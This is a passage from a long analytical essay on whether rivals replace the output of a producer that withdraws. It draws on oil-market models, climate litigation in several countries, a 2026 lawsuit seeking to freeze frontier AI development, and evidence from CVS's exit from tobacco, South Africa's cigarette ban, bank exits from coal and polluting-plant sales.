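OPEC's response may matter more than either elasticity. When Fæhn and colleagues assumed that OPEC would adjust its output to keep the oil price fixed, the benefit of withholding Norwegian oil almost disappeared. When they assumed that it would keep its output fixed, the benefit rose from 35% to 49% of the oil's emissions. Rystad treated OPEC as an ordinary competitor, arguing that its market power matters less in the long run. But Harstad recalls that when American shale oil flooded the market, OPEC first pumped more to defend its market share. An ordinary competitor would have pumped less.

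Other governments don't simply follow the price either. When oil is cheap, Harstad notes, the Norwegian industry argues that opening new fields is especially important to keep its skilled workers. If other countries do the same, their output responds less to the price than a model of profit-seeking companies would predict, and the replacement share is lower. It would also be lower if one country's restraint persuaded others to follow. SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* quotes Lazarus as saying that leadership may be "similarly important" to the direct effect. That is possible, but a government that stops in the hope that others will follow is relying on a political forecast that can't be checked with these models.

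Most of the estimates also compare two states of the market and leave out the decades between them. Oil Change International (2023), a campaign group, objected that Rystad had ignored carbon lock-in, the tendency of pipelines, power plants and other long-lived equipment to keep people using the fuel they were built for. Cheap fuel can also discourage investment in alternatives. Harstad cites work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showing that American innovation in electricity shifted away from green technology during the shale gas boom. The timing alone does not prove that the gas caused the shift, but if it did, the models understate the benefit of withholding supply.

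Some economists think that the world will eventually extract all of its cheap oil whatever happens to the price. If one producer cut its output, its rivals would then pump their own oil sooner but no more of it in total, so the replacement share over the whole period would be zero. Prest and colleagues reject this view, as they find little evidence that producers behave this way and expect that some oil will stay in the ground because of alternatives.

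The formula also assumes that the incumbent stops producing and does nothing else. If a country cuts its own oil consumption by as much as its production, the price doesn't move and rivals have no reason to pump more. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) considers how governments can reduce leakage by combining cuts to production and consumption. Norway produces about seven times as much oil as it uses, so it could not do this on a large scale unless importing countries also cut their consumption.

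Harstad proposed another solution in a 2012 paper called "Buy Coal!". Countries that want to reduce extraction could buy the foreign deposits that are only just worth exploiting and leave them in the ground. A small price rise would then bring in no new supply, because the deposits it would have made profitable would no longer be available. Fæhn and colleagues call the result promising but warn that the buyer may not know what a deposit is worth, that contracts cannot cover everything and that bargaining may fail.

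## How courts have ruled on the claim

In a judicial review, judges ask whether an official had lawful and reasonable grounds for accepting the replacement claim, whereas in a hearing on the merits they decide for themselves whether it is true. An official can therefore win a judicial review even if the claim is probably false, or lose one because nobody supported the claim, even though it is true.

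### American coal and Arctic oil

For years American officials defended coal leases on federal land by saying that if companies did not mine the coal there, they would mine the same amount elsewhere. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* calls this the "perfect substitution" theory. It amounts to a replacement share of 1.

A federal appeals court rejected the replacement claim in 2017. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases public land to mining companies, had approved four leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. BLM accepted that burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of American emissions in 2008. But it concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference.

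Two environmental groups, WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club, sued the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies compare the environmental effects of going ahead with those of not going ahead. Courts presume that an agency's decision is valid, so the groups had to prove otherwise, and WildEarth Guardians had given BLM no data to show that rival mines would struggle to replace so much coal at the same price. But Judge Briscoe (2017), in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, found that BLM's record also contained nothing about how much coal other mines had, how fast they could extract it or how much more it would cost.

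One of BLM's main sources was evidence against its assumption. This government forecast for 2030 included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more and Americans burned 16% less of it. BLM's lawyers replied that growing demand for electricity would override any price effect, but the agency had never examined this. Even if demand grew, coal use could still be lower without the leases than with them. Briscoe held that the assumption was unsupported, and also irrational because it contradicted basic supply and demand.

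BLM also made the strong form of the claim, writing that the replacement coal would be "more costly, less environmentally compliant" and would leave more damage behind. This undermines the weak form, because power companies will buy less coal if it costs more. Wyoming, which had joined the case on BLM's side, made a better argument on appeal, that other mines in the same basin could supply coal just as cheaply. That may have been right, but the judges were reviewing the reasons BLM had given, and this wasn't one of them.

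The groups won less than they wanted. The judges told BLM to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them. The judges also didn't say how much of the coal others would replace. If rivals had replaced 90% of it with coal of the same quality, the leases would still have added 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. NEPA lets an agency choose the more harmful option if it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons, so BLM could have published that figure and still approved the leases.

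In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the court faulted the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's economic analysis of Liberty, an oil project off the north coast of Alaska. The bureau said that refusing the project would raise emissions, because companies would drill instead in places with weaker environmental rules, but its calculation left out oil consumption abroad. Judge Richard Paez, quoted in Technology Times, said that Liberty would add to world supply and lower the price, and "once prices drop, foreign consumers will buy and consume more oil".

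Courthouse News reports that the agency had dealt with foreign buyers in an appendix, where it called the effect on them "negligible" without estimating it. Leaving them out makes demand look less responsive to price than it is, which exaggerates the replacement share. The judges said the agency had to estimate the emissions from foreign consumption or explain thoroughly why it could not. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, they cancelled the approval, though they disagreed with the challengers about the agency's calculation methods.

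An Alaskan judge found the same mistake in 2021 in the review of Willow, a much larger oil project. The government then estimated foreign consumption and approved a smaller version of Willow in 2023. In 2025 an appeals court let that approval stand despite finding an unrelated fault in it. The better estimate of replacement gave the public more information but did not stop the project.

### Less scrutiny after 2025

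The Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully studying the drilling that the line would encourage and the refining of the oil it would carry. All eight justices who heard the case disagreed. Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts must give agencies substantial deference on how broad and detailed their environmental reviews should be. He added that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

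Perfect substitution was not the deciding issue in the case, and agencies must still act reasonably and explain themselves, so BLM's unsupported assertion might fail even now. The demand in *Bernhardt* for an estimate of foreign oil consumption looks more vulnerable, because a judge might now let the agency decide whether to make one. Kavanaugh also wrote that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed study unless the agency might have decided differently after a better one.

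Agencies may also be able to avoid the issue by treating the burning of the fuel as somebody else's project. An agency that does this doesn't have to count the emissions, so it has no need to argue that someone else would have caused them. As a result, American courts will probably see less evidence about replacement.

### Australian courts on both sides

Queensland's Land Court hears objections to proposed mines and advises the state government. It accepted the replacement claim for two very large coal mines, Alpha in 2014 and Carmichael in 2015, finding that power stations abroad would get their coal elsewhere if the mines did not open. Conservationists appealed over Alpha and lost in 2016. The appeal judges agreed that emissions from exported coal could be relevant to the public interest. But the Land Court had found as a fact that refusing the mine would not reduce those emissions, and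 it was not the appeal judges' role to rehear the evidence.

In 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, came to the opposite conclusion about Rocky Hill, a proposed mine near the town of Gloucester that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking. The state had refused permission and the company, Gloucester Resources, had appealed, so Preston had to decide the application afresh. The company argued that if the mine wasn't built, steelmakers would buy from new mines in other countries, with the same emissions or worse.

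Preston found that the company had not substantiated this claim. It was not certain that anyone would open the other mines, and the countries concerned had their own commitments under the 2015 Paris climate agreement. He also held that, whatever the market did, an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might have the same impact. Philosophers make much the same point when they say that someone who does harm is not innocent just because someone else would have done it.

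Preston's reasoning has a weakness. When he considered whether steelmakers needed Rocky Hill, he found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. If those mines would actually have raised their output to do so, the replacement share would have been high, whatever happened in other countries. He would still have refused the mine, though, because of its effects on the landscape and the community.

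The Queensland Land Court reversed its position on the replacement claim in November 2022. Waratah Coal, owned by the businessman Clive Palmer, wanted to dig a thermal coal mine in the same region as Carmichael. Burning the coal would have released about 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Waratah said the mine would not increase total emissions, and might reduce them, because its coal would displace poorer-quality coal.

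Fleur Kingham, the court's president, did not have to follow her predecessors' findings of fact and was not persuaded that the mine would make no difference. She recommended that the state refuse it, partly because of the harm climate change would do to the human rights of people in Queensland. She considered the emissions even though foreign power stations would produce them.

Six months later Tanya Plibersek, then federal environment minister, also accepted the claim when deciding whether to reconsider the climate effects of two coal mine expansions in New South Wales, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. Under federal law, an indirect consequence generally counts as an impact only if the project is a "substantial cause" of it. Plibersek decided that the mines would not be a substantial cause of those effects, partly because buyers would get coal from other suppliers if the expansions did not go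 ahead.

An environmental group from central Queensland challenged the minister's decisions in the Federal Court and lost in October 2023, then lost again before three appeal judges in May 2024. Both courts decided that the law left the judgement to the minister and that she had not broken it. Neither decided that other suppliers would replace the coal. The appeal judges also suggested that the law was badly suited to a threat like climate change.

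Kingham weighed the evidence herself, whereas the federal judges only checked whether Plibersek had stayed within her powers, so Kingham's ruling does not really conflict with the two about Plibersek. The Federal Court had taken a similar approach in 2016, when ACF, the conservation group that mocked the "drug dealer's defence", challenged the federal approval of Carmichael. ACF lost that case and its appeal.

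### Shell in the Dutch courts

Those cases were all about permission to start a project. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, instead asked judges to make an existing company cut its emissions. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn.

Shell had argued that the order would achieve nothing because competitors would take its place. The judges doubted this, because other companies also had to respond to the Paris agreement. They added that the argument would fail even if it were true, because Shell was responsible for its own part of the problem and every reduction leaves more room under the world's limit on emissions. If competitors fully replaced Shell, there would be no overall reduction, so the second reason would not apply, but the first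 still would.

The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil company should cut its customers' emissions. It also accepted part of the replacement claim. Much of the fuel Shell sells comes from other companies' wells, so Shell could have obeyed the order by reselling less of that fuel, and another trader would have sold it to the same drivers.

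This is sound economics, because a company that stops reselling petrol does not remove any from the market, so the price need not rise and nobody has a reason to use less. The replacement share is then close to 1, as Shell's former chief executive Ben van Beurden had implied in 2021. If Shell stopped extracting oil, rivals would probably replace only part of it. Milieudefensie had cited research showing that limits on production do reduce emissions, but the order it wanted did not specifically limit production, and Milieudefensie had to show that the order would do some good.

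The judges were much less sympathetic to new oil and gas fields. They said oil companies could reasonably be expected to consider how adding to the supply of fossil fuels might hold back the energy transition, and that Shell's planned investments could be at odds with this. Milieudefensie seems to have acted on these remarks. NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026) reports a new suit against the company's plans to produce more gas.

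Wael Sawan, who succeeded van Beurden, still states the claim broadly. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes him saying that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel and gas. That is largely true if Shell could comply by reselling less, but not if a court ordered it to extract less.

Milieudefensie took the original case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. According to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026), Shell called a binding target both ineffective and counter-productive, which makes both the weak and the strong claim. The court will check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings, but it will not consider new facts, so a win for Milieudefensie would probably not rest on better evidence about what Shell's competitors would do. Chambers, in *Climate Change Regulation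 2026* (2026), expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

### Britain and Norway

The claim failed in England in September 2024. West Cumbria Mining had permission to open a coal mine at Whitehaven, on the north-west coast, to supply steelmakers. The company had argued that its coal would displace American coal and so cause no net increase in emissions. Britain's Supreme Court had ruled that June that planners must assess the emissions from burning the oil that a new well would produce. A High Court judge, David Holgate, then cancelled the permission for the mine and called the assumption of no net increase legally flawed.

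Norwegian judges first treated replacement as a matter for politicians. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court upheld exploration licences in the Barents Sea, and noted that the net effect of exporting oil and gas was complicated and disputed. But in January 2024 the Oslo District Court ruled that the approvals of three oil and gas fields were invalid, because the state had not properly assessed the emissions from burning their output, and the state appealed. In May 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, confirmed that such emissions are effects of a project even if someone else burns the fuel.

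The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the older Barents Sea licences in October 2025 and found that Norway had not violated anyone's rights. But it said that before a state lets a company produce oil or gas, it must quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. A government can still argue that the net effect is small, but it has to start from the full amount of those emissions. Neither European court settled the dispute between Rystad and Vista over how much of Norway's oil others would replace.

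### Who has to prove it

Much of the disagreement among these courts comes from which side had the burden of proof. Doubt about replacement counted against Gloucester Resources and Waratah, which wanted permission to mine, and against Milieudefensie, which wanted an order against Shell. People who challenge an official's decision have the hardest task, because they usually have to show that the official broke the law or reasoned irrationally. WildEarth Guardians succeeded only because BLM had assumed full replacement without support.

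Both sides can easily read too much into a ruling. The judges in the Plibersek cases never decided whether other exporters would fill the gap, so a coal company can't cite those cases as proof that they would. Preston found that Gloucester Resources had not proved its claim, which doesn't mean the claim was false. Judges seldom estimate the replacement share, and nobody can test the strong form of the claim without that number.

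Rulings in which judges examined how replacement would work are more useful for that purpose. Briscoe and Paez both considered how supply affects price, and the Dutch appeal judges distinguished resale from production. Their reasoning agrees with the economic models.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to halt frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the companies' best on the day of the suit, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems run research into more capable systems on their own.

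The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The plaintiffs are attacking Anthropic's openly stated premise that powerful AI is coming regardless.

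Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November and no judge had ruled. None of the companies had therefore made the replacement claim in the case by then.

The companies could raise the claim in at least two ways. California's law forbids "unfair" business practices, and some courts judge unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. A company could say its work is useful because someone more careless would otherwise lead the field. (The law also forbids "unlawful" practices, but courts do not weigh harm against usefulness when deciding whether a practice is unlawful.) Or a company could argue, as Shell did, that the order the nonprofits want would not work. The nonprofits have to justify the order, so they could not simply wait for the companies to prove that others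 would take over.

The usual version of the claim would be awkward because the companies most likely to replace one another are co-defendants. If Anthropic told the judge that OpenAI was more careless, it would help the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI, and OpenAI could make the same accusation against Anthropic. An order would also bind all five defendants without requiring them to agree on anything. That matters because, as Bot Mutiny notes, another group of plaintiffs has accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

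The companies would have to argue instead that developers outside the case, most obviously in China, would overtake them. The federal government argued similarly in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that growing emissions in China and India would cancel out any cut from regulating American cars. The Supreme Court replied that a cut at home would slow the growth in global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". That reasoning suits carbon dioxide, where every tonne adds to the harm, but it applies less well to AI if the main danger is a single catastrophe, which a Chinese system could cause as easily as an American one. Even so, a company making this argument would need evidence that Chinese developers would do more, or do it sooner, because the Americans had stopped.

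The ordinary replacement claim fits Florida's case against OpenAI better, because the case involves only one developer. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported in September that the state had asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An order would leave Anthropic and Google free to continue, so OpenAI could plausibly say that they would take its customers. Instead, a spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

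The nonprofits may lose before anyone argues about the replacement claim. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits have good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for the order they want. Evidence that AI systems are dangerous does not establish that the law lets a judge suspend a whole category of technological development.

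## What happened when tobacco, coal and oil businesses stopped or sold

Courts and economists have mostly had to predict what rivals would do, because companies seldom give up a profitable product voluntarily. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, did so on 3 September 2014, when it stopped selling tobacco in more than 7,800 shops. Becker's Hospital Review put the lost sales at about $2 billion a year. Nearly all of CVS's customers could buy the same brands at a petrol station or supermarket, so rivals could very easily have made those sales instead.

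Since a cigarette does the same harm whoever sells it, stopping did some good if even a few smokers didn't take their custom elsewhere.

### Where CVS's smokers went

In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) followed 8,952 households that scanned all their shopping for a market research firm and had bought cigarettes that summer. They counted a household as having stopped if it went six months without buying cigarettes during the following year.

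| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs bought in three months | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

The raw percentages exaggerate CVS's effect. Households that bought only at CVS bought few cigarettes, and someone who smokes a pack every three weeks may easily go six months without buying one. After adjusting for income, age, and how much and how often each household bought, Polinski and colleagues found that CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop than households that had never bought cigarettes at CVS. There were only 185 CVS-only households, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 81%. Households that had bought at both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than anyone else.

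The researchers also compared total cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with those in Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where it had no shops. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over the next eight months than they otherwise would have, a fall of 1%.

CVS thought it had 1.5–2% of the American tobacco market before it stopped, and its share in those 13 states was presumably higher. If it was 2%, rivals replaced half of what CVS had sold, and if it was 3%, they replaced two-thirds. That is close to the economists' estimates for oil, but it relies on a 1% fall in total sales, and that figure is shaky. When CVS cleared its shelves, sales rose immediately by an estimated half a pack per smoker per month. The rise was not statistically significant, and Polinski and colleagues left it out of their total, but including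 it would remove nearly four-fifths of the 95 million-pack reduction. The total also works out at about five packs per smoker, which is 3% of what someone who smokes 14 cigarettes a day buys in eight months, not 1%.

All six researchers worked for CVS at the time. The company paid for the study, helped design and analyse it, and approved the paper. It had given up a lot of money and had an interest in showing the decision worked.

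Independent researchers have found smaller effects in the same direction. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy*, used a national survey that the Census Bureau ran before and after CVS stopped selling tobacco. People who smoked only on some days cut down. In the cities where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, they smoked 29% fewer cigarettes on the days they smoked, relative to cities without CVS. Daily smokers showed no significant change. Occasional smokers account for at most 7% or 8% of the cigarettes in the survey, so even a 29% cut would lower the total by only about 2%, which is compatible with a 1% fall in sales.

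*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) found that attempts to quit rose by about 2% in counties with many CVS stores. It found no effect in rural areas, and no shift from daily to occasional smoking anywhere.

Phillips and colleagues think that much of the effect came from impulse purchases. In the surveys they cite, smokers said that between 11% and 30% of their cigarette purchases were unplanned. A customer who goes in for shampoo and sees no cigarettes behind the till may not make a separate trip to get some. In the economic models of oil and coal, rivals replace only part of the lost supply because the price rises, but CVS was too small a seller to move the price of cigarettes much. CVS also accompanied its decision with a large advertising campaign that urged people to quit, so the studies measure the combined effect of the campaign and the end of sales.

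CVS was a reseller, as Shell is at many of its petrol stations, and the Dutch appeal court reasoned that another trader would replace a reseller's sales. CVS's experience suggests that this is nearly right, at least for things people buy on impulse, though few people buy petrol that way.

### South Africa's five-month ban

South Africa banned tobacco sales from 27 March to 17 August 2020 to protect hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Philip Morris International has since used the result as a warning about what happens when legal sellers leave the market.

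Smokers found other sellers. Economists at the University of Cape Town surveyed them online twice during the ban and once after it. *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) reports that 93% of those who kept smoking bought cigarettes during the lockdown. By June they were paying an average of 5.69 rand per cigarette, up from 1.67 rand in March. About 9% said they had quit, and the rest had cut down by an average of 18%.

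Some of the replacement cigarettes came from the same factories. From May the government let manufacturers produce for export. *A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* describes press reports that at least two-thirds of those cigarettes never left the country.

The survey's figures suggest that illicit sellers replaced roughly 64% of the sales that legal sellers lost during the ban, even though a large black market already existed. If the quitters had smoked as much as everyone else, total smoking fell by about a quarter. Of every 100 cigarettes smoked before the ban, legal sellers had supplied about 70 and illicit sellers about 30. During the ban, illicit sellers supplied all of the remaining 75, about 45 more than before. This estimate ignores cigarettes that smokers had stocked up on beforehand, which would lower the replacement share.

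The sample was far from typical, though, because the researchers recruited partly through a petition against the ban, and their respondents smoked almost twice as much as the average South African smoker. *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* (Van Walbeek, Hill and Filby, 2023) used a better sample of 737 smokers from a broadly representative telephone survey. Of these, 7.8% quit during the ban, but more than half of those who quit had started again by the end of the year. Only 3.5% of the smokers surveyed stayed off cigarettes both during the ban and after it.

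This evidence is not much help in predicting what would happen if one company left, because it could understate or overstate replacement. A single company's customers could switch to a legal rival in the same shop at about the same price, which is far easier than finding a smuggler and paying three times as much. The replacement share for one company would then be higher than South Africa's. But South Africa's smokers also knew that the ban would end, which gave them less reason to quit than a permanent change would have, and the government offered them no help with quitting.

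The ban is better evidence of how a pause affects the company that pauses. The multinational brands made up 77% of the cigarettes in the online sample in March and under 23% in June. In September, a month after the ban ended, they had recovered only to 64%. Smaller local manufacturers gained most of the share the multinationals lost, and they sold many of their cigarettes at prices too low to include the full tax. The multinationals had been losing market share to these firms for years, so the ban may only have accelerated the change. Still, it is some evidence for a company's fear that it would not get its market back after a temporary stop.

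### When most of the banks left coal

Coal companies borrow heavily, and since about 2015 many banks have promised to lend them less or nothing. The replacement claim can be made about these banks too, because a coal company can use another lender's money just as well. The experience of Whitehaven, an Australian coal company, seemed to confirm this in 2020, when its finance chief said that its banks supported it well. By 2023 he was saying that it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

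Green and Vallee (2024) quote both remarks at the start of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, the most careful study of these policies. They recorded which banks each coal company had used between 2009 and 2013, before most of the policies existed, and compared companies whose banks later adopted strict policies with companies in the same country whose banks did not. A company with substantially more exposure to departing banks (one standard deviation) raised about 20% less debt each year. Green and Vallee detected no borrowing from new banks to make up the difference, and the companies didn't sell more shares instead.

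After 2015, a coal power plant whose owner had that much more exposure was also 41% more likely to retire in any given year. Before 2015, when few of the policies were in force, exposure made no difference to retirements. Green and Vallee also found that the exposed companies had not been borrowing less beforehand. Both results make it less likely that banks had simply dropped clients that were already failing.

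*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, published in a journal in 2025, estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2015 and 2021, down from an earlier estimate of one gigaton. Even the lower figure may be too high. When a coal plant closes, its customers still want electricity, and some of it may come from another coal plant that runs for more hours. A comparison between plants exposed to the policies and unexposed plants would then count the closure as a saving without subtracting the extra emissions at the other plant.

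Other exits by banks failed. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, in which the American Justice Department pressed some banks to drop certain kinds of business, which found that borrowers replaced all the credit they lost. Another study found that banks that had promised to stop financing mountaintop removal, a destructive way of mining coal, kept lending.

The most likely reason for the difference is the number of banks involved. The banks that adopted coal policies had been providing 60% of the industry's debt, whereas Operation Choke Point affected only a few lenders. A single bank can truthfully say that another would make the loan, but this stops being true once most lenders have left. The banks that left coal had signed no binding agreement, and some of them must have left while the replacement claim was still true for them.

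Alperen Gözlügöl, who teaches law at the London School of Economics, doubts that coal is a good guide to other industries. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026), he argues that most research finds that new lenders replace those that leave, and that coal may be unusual because its poor prospects deter all lenders at once. He expects replacements where demand for a product is still strong. One of his examples of replacement does come from coal, where Japanese and Chinese lenders stepped in when Australian banks stopped financing the industry.

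Green and Vallee's method deals with part of this objection. If coal's decline were the whole explanation, companies in the same country would have suffered alike, whichever banks they used. But the decline may explain why no other lender wanted the business, so an oil company with large proven reserves would probably have less trouble finding a new bank. Gözlügöl also points out that American banks have been dropping their fossil fuel pledges under political pressure, which would make it easier to replace the lenders that remain committed.

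### Selling a factory to somebody else

CVS stopped selling tobacco, but a company under pressure more often sells the offending part of its business. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, measured how much pressure American industrial firms faced from investors, rating agencies, politicians and the public. When pressure rose by one standard deviation, a firm became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, and between 9% and 31% more likely to close one or clean one up.

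The three economists then followed 888 plants that changed hands between 2000 and 2020, including refineries, chemical works and steel mills. American law makes such plants report the toxic chemicals they release, so the economists could compare how each plant changed after its sale with changes at unsold plants. They found no difference in pollution or in efforts to reduce it. The sellers' and buyers' other plants didn't get cleaner either.

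The sellers' environmental ratings rose, and their annual chance of facing enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7%. Many sold to a supplier, customer or joint venture partner and could keep buying what the plant made. Qiping Xu, one of the researchers, said in *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025) that the sales were legal but amounted to a "cosmetic" change in what the firm owned.

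People usually cite this study against companies that boast about selling dirty assets. It is good evidence against them, and almost as good against companies that refuse to sell on the grounds that the buyer would be worse. The buyers looked like the careless owners those companies warn about. They were more likely to be private, less likely to have an environmental rating, and more often based in Republican counties, where Duchin and colleagues expected less pressure over pollution. Yet on average they polluted no more than the sellers had, so the conduct gap was about zero.

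One reason may be that a plant keeps its equipment, most of its workers and its legal limits when it is sold. In a country with weaker rules, a new owner would be freer to abandon the old standard.

The way firms choose what to sell could also hide some deterioration. The 2022 draft of *Sustainability or Greenwashing* reports that firms tended to sell their more polluting plants, and to do so after an embarrassing environmental incident. A plant that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve without any change of owner. If the sold plants would have improved under their old owners but didn't under the new ones, the buyers may have been slightly worse. The paper's many comparisons would reveal a large effect of this kind. Even so, an average over 888 sales could include some buyers who let standards collapse and others who raised them.

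### Private owners, and the rules they face

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) matched US EPA records with company accounts for 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms emitted less greenhouse gas than comparable listed firms, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the EPA penalised them less often. Firms owned by private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, emitted about as much as listed ones. These findings don't support a simple version of the concern among environmental groups, who often worry about polluting assets passing from listed companies to private ones because private owners publish less and have no public shareholders to embarrass them.

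Shive and Forster found that private firms are cleaner, but the plants in the other study didn't get cleaner when private buyers took them over. The results probably differ because the studies cover different owners. Among energy companies, the most common kind of private firm in Shive and Forster's data is a cooperative owned by its electricity customers. Those owners breathe the local air, and a cooperative is not a typical buyer of a second-hand refinery. The data also leave out the most secretive private firms, which critics fear most.

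A more basic problem is that Shive and Forster compared firms that were already private with firms that were already listed, and careful owners may prefer to stay private. Their result held after they adjusted for the kinds of firm that tend to list. But comparing owners can't show what would happen to a particular plant if one kind of owner sold it to the other.

*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Bellon studied the chemicals that companies pumped into 166,279 American oil and gas wells between 2010 and 2021. Companies extract oil from shale by cracking the rock with pressurized water, and some of the chemicals they add are toxic. Private equity ownership cut the use of toxic chemicals by about 25% in states that enforced environmental law strictly and by about 52% in states where most voters supported the Democrats.

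The results were different on federal and Native American land. The Obama administration had written strict rules for wells there, but a court blocked them in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. Companies then had little reason to expect regulation until a new lawsuit revived the threat in 2018. Wells there owned by private equity-backed companies used about 40% more toxic chemicals than similar wells elsewhere.

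Bellon argues that this happens because these owners care more single-mindedly about profit than others do. They spend money on avoiding pollution only when pollution might bring fines and lawsuits. He also looked at deals in which private equity funds paid for wells without controlling the company that drilled them. Chemical use in strict states didn't fall in those deals, which suggests that the owners' control mattered, rather than their money.

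The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Another version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* reports an average cut of 70% in toxic chemicals across all locations, a claim absent from the July 2022 abstract. But the pattern would help explain why Shive and Forster found no difference between private equity and listed firms, since large effects in opposite directions can cancel in a national average.

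On this evidence, the difference in conduct between a company and its replacement depends on the law as well as on the owner. The same private equity fund can be a better operator than the company it replaces in one state and a worse one in another. So a company's claim that its replacement would be reckless is partly a claim about the local rules. If the company also lobbies against those rules, it makes the reckless conduct it cites as its reason to stay more likely.

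### Oil fields in Nigeria

The best-known example of a worse company taking over comes from Nigeria, where enforcement is weak. In 2021 Shell, Total and Eni sold their shares in a group of Niger Delta oil fields to a Nigerian company. One of the fields, Umuechem, had little routine flaring, which means burning off the gas that comes up with the oil. After the sale, flaring there increased so sharply that satellites detected it.

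The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, publicised the case in its 2022 report *Transferred Emissions*. EDF looked at about 3,000 oil and gas deals from 2017 to 2021. Deals that moved assets from companies with net-zero targets to companies without them were more than twice as common as deals in the other direction.

EDF's count shows that the new owners had made fewer promises than the sellers, but not that they polluted more. The factory buyers in Duchin and colleagues' study also faced less pressure than the sellers, yet they polluted no more. Umuechem does show how a new owner behaved, but EDF picked it because it was striking, so it may not be typical. Flaring also depends on how much oil a field is pumping and whether its gas-capture equipment is working. A new owner that revived a neglected field might flare more in total without being more careless per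 barrel.

That possibility should not comfort the seller. A large oil company that has lost interest in a field may let the field's output decline for years. If the buyer then invests in new wells, the field produces more oil than it would have under the seller, and its replacement share is above 1. The models discussed earlier don't account for this, because in them a rival responds only to a higher price.

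Shell made a much larger sale in March 2025, when it transferred its whole Nigerian onshore subsidiary to Renaissance, a group of mostly Nigerian companies. The subsidiary kept its staff, which makes a sudden change in standards less likely. Shell also agreed to lend the subsidiary money, and kept its own stake in the plant that liquefies gas from the same fields. This resembles the American factory sales, in which the seller often kept doing business with the factory.

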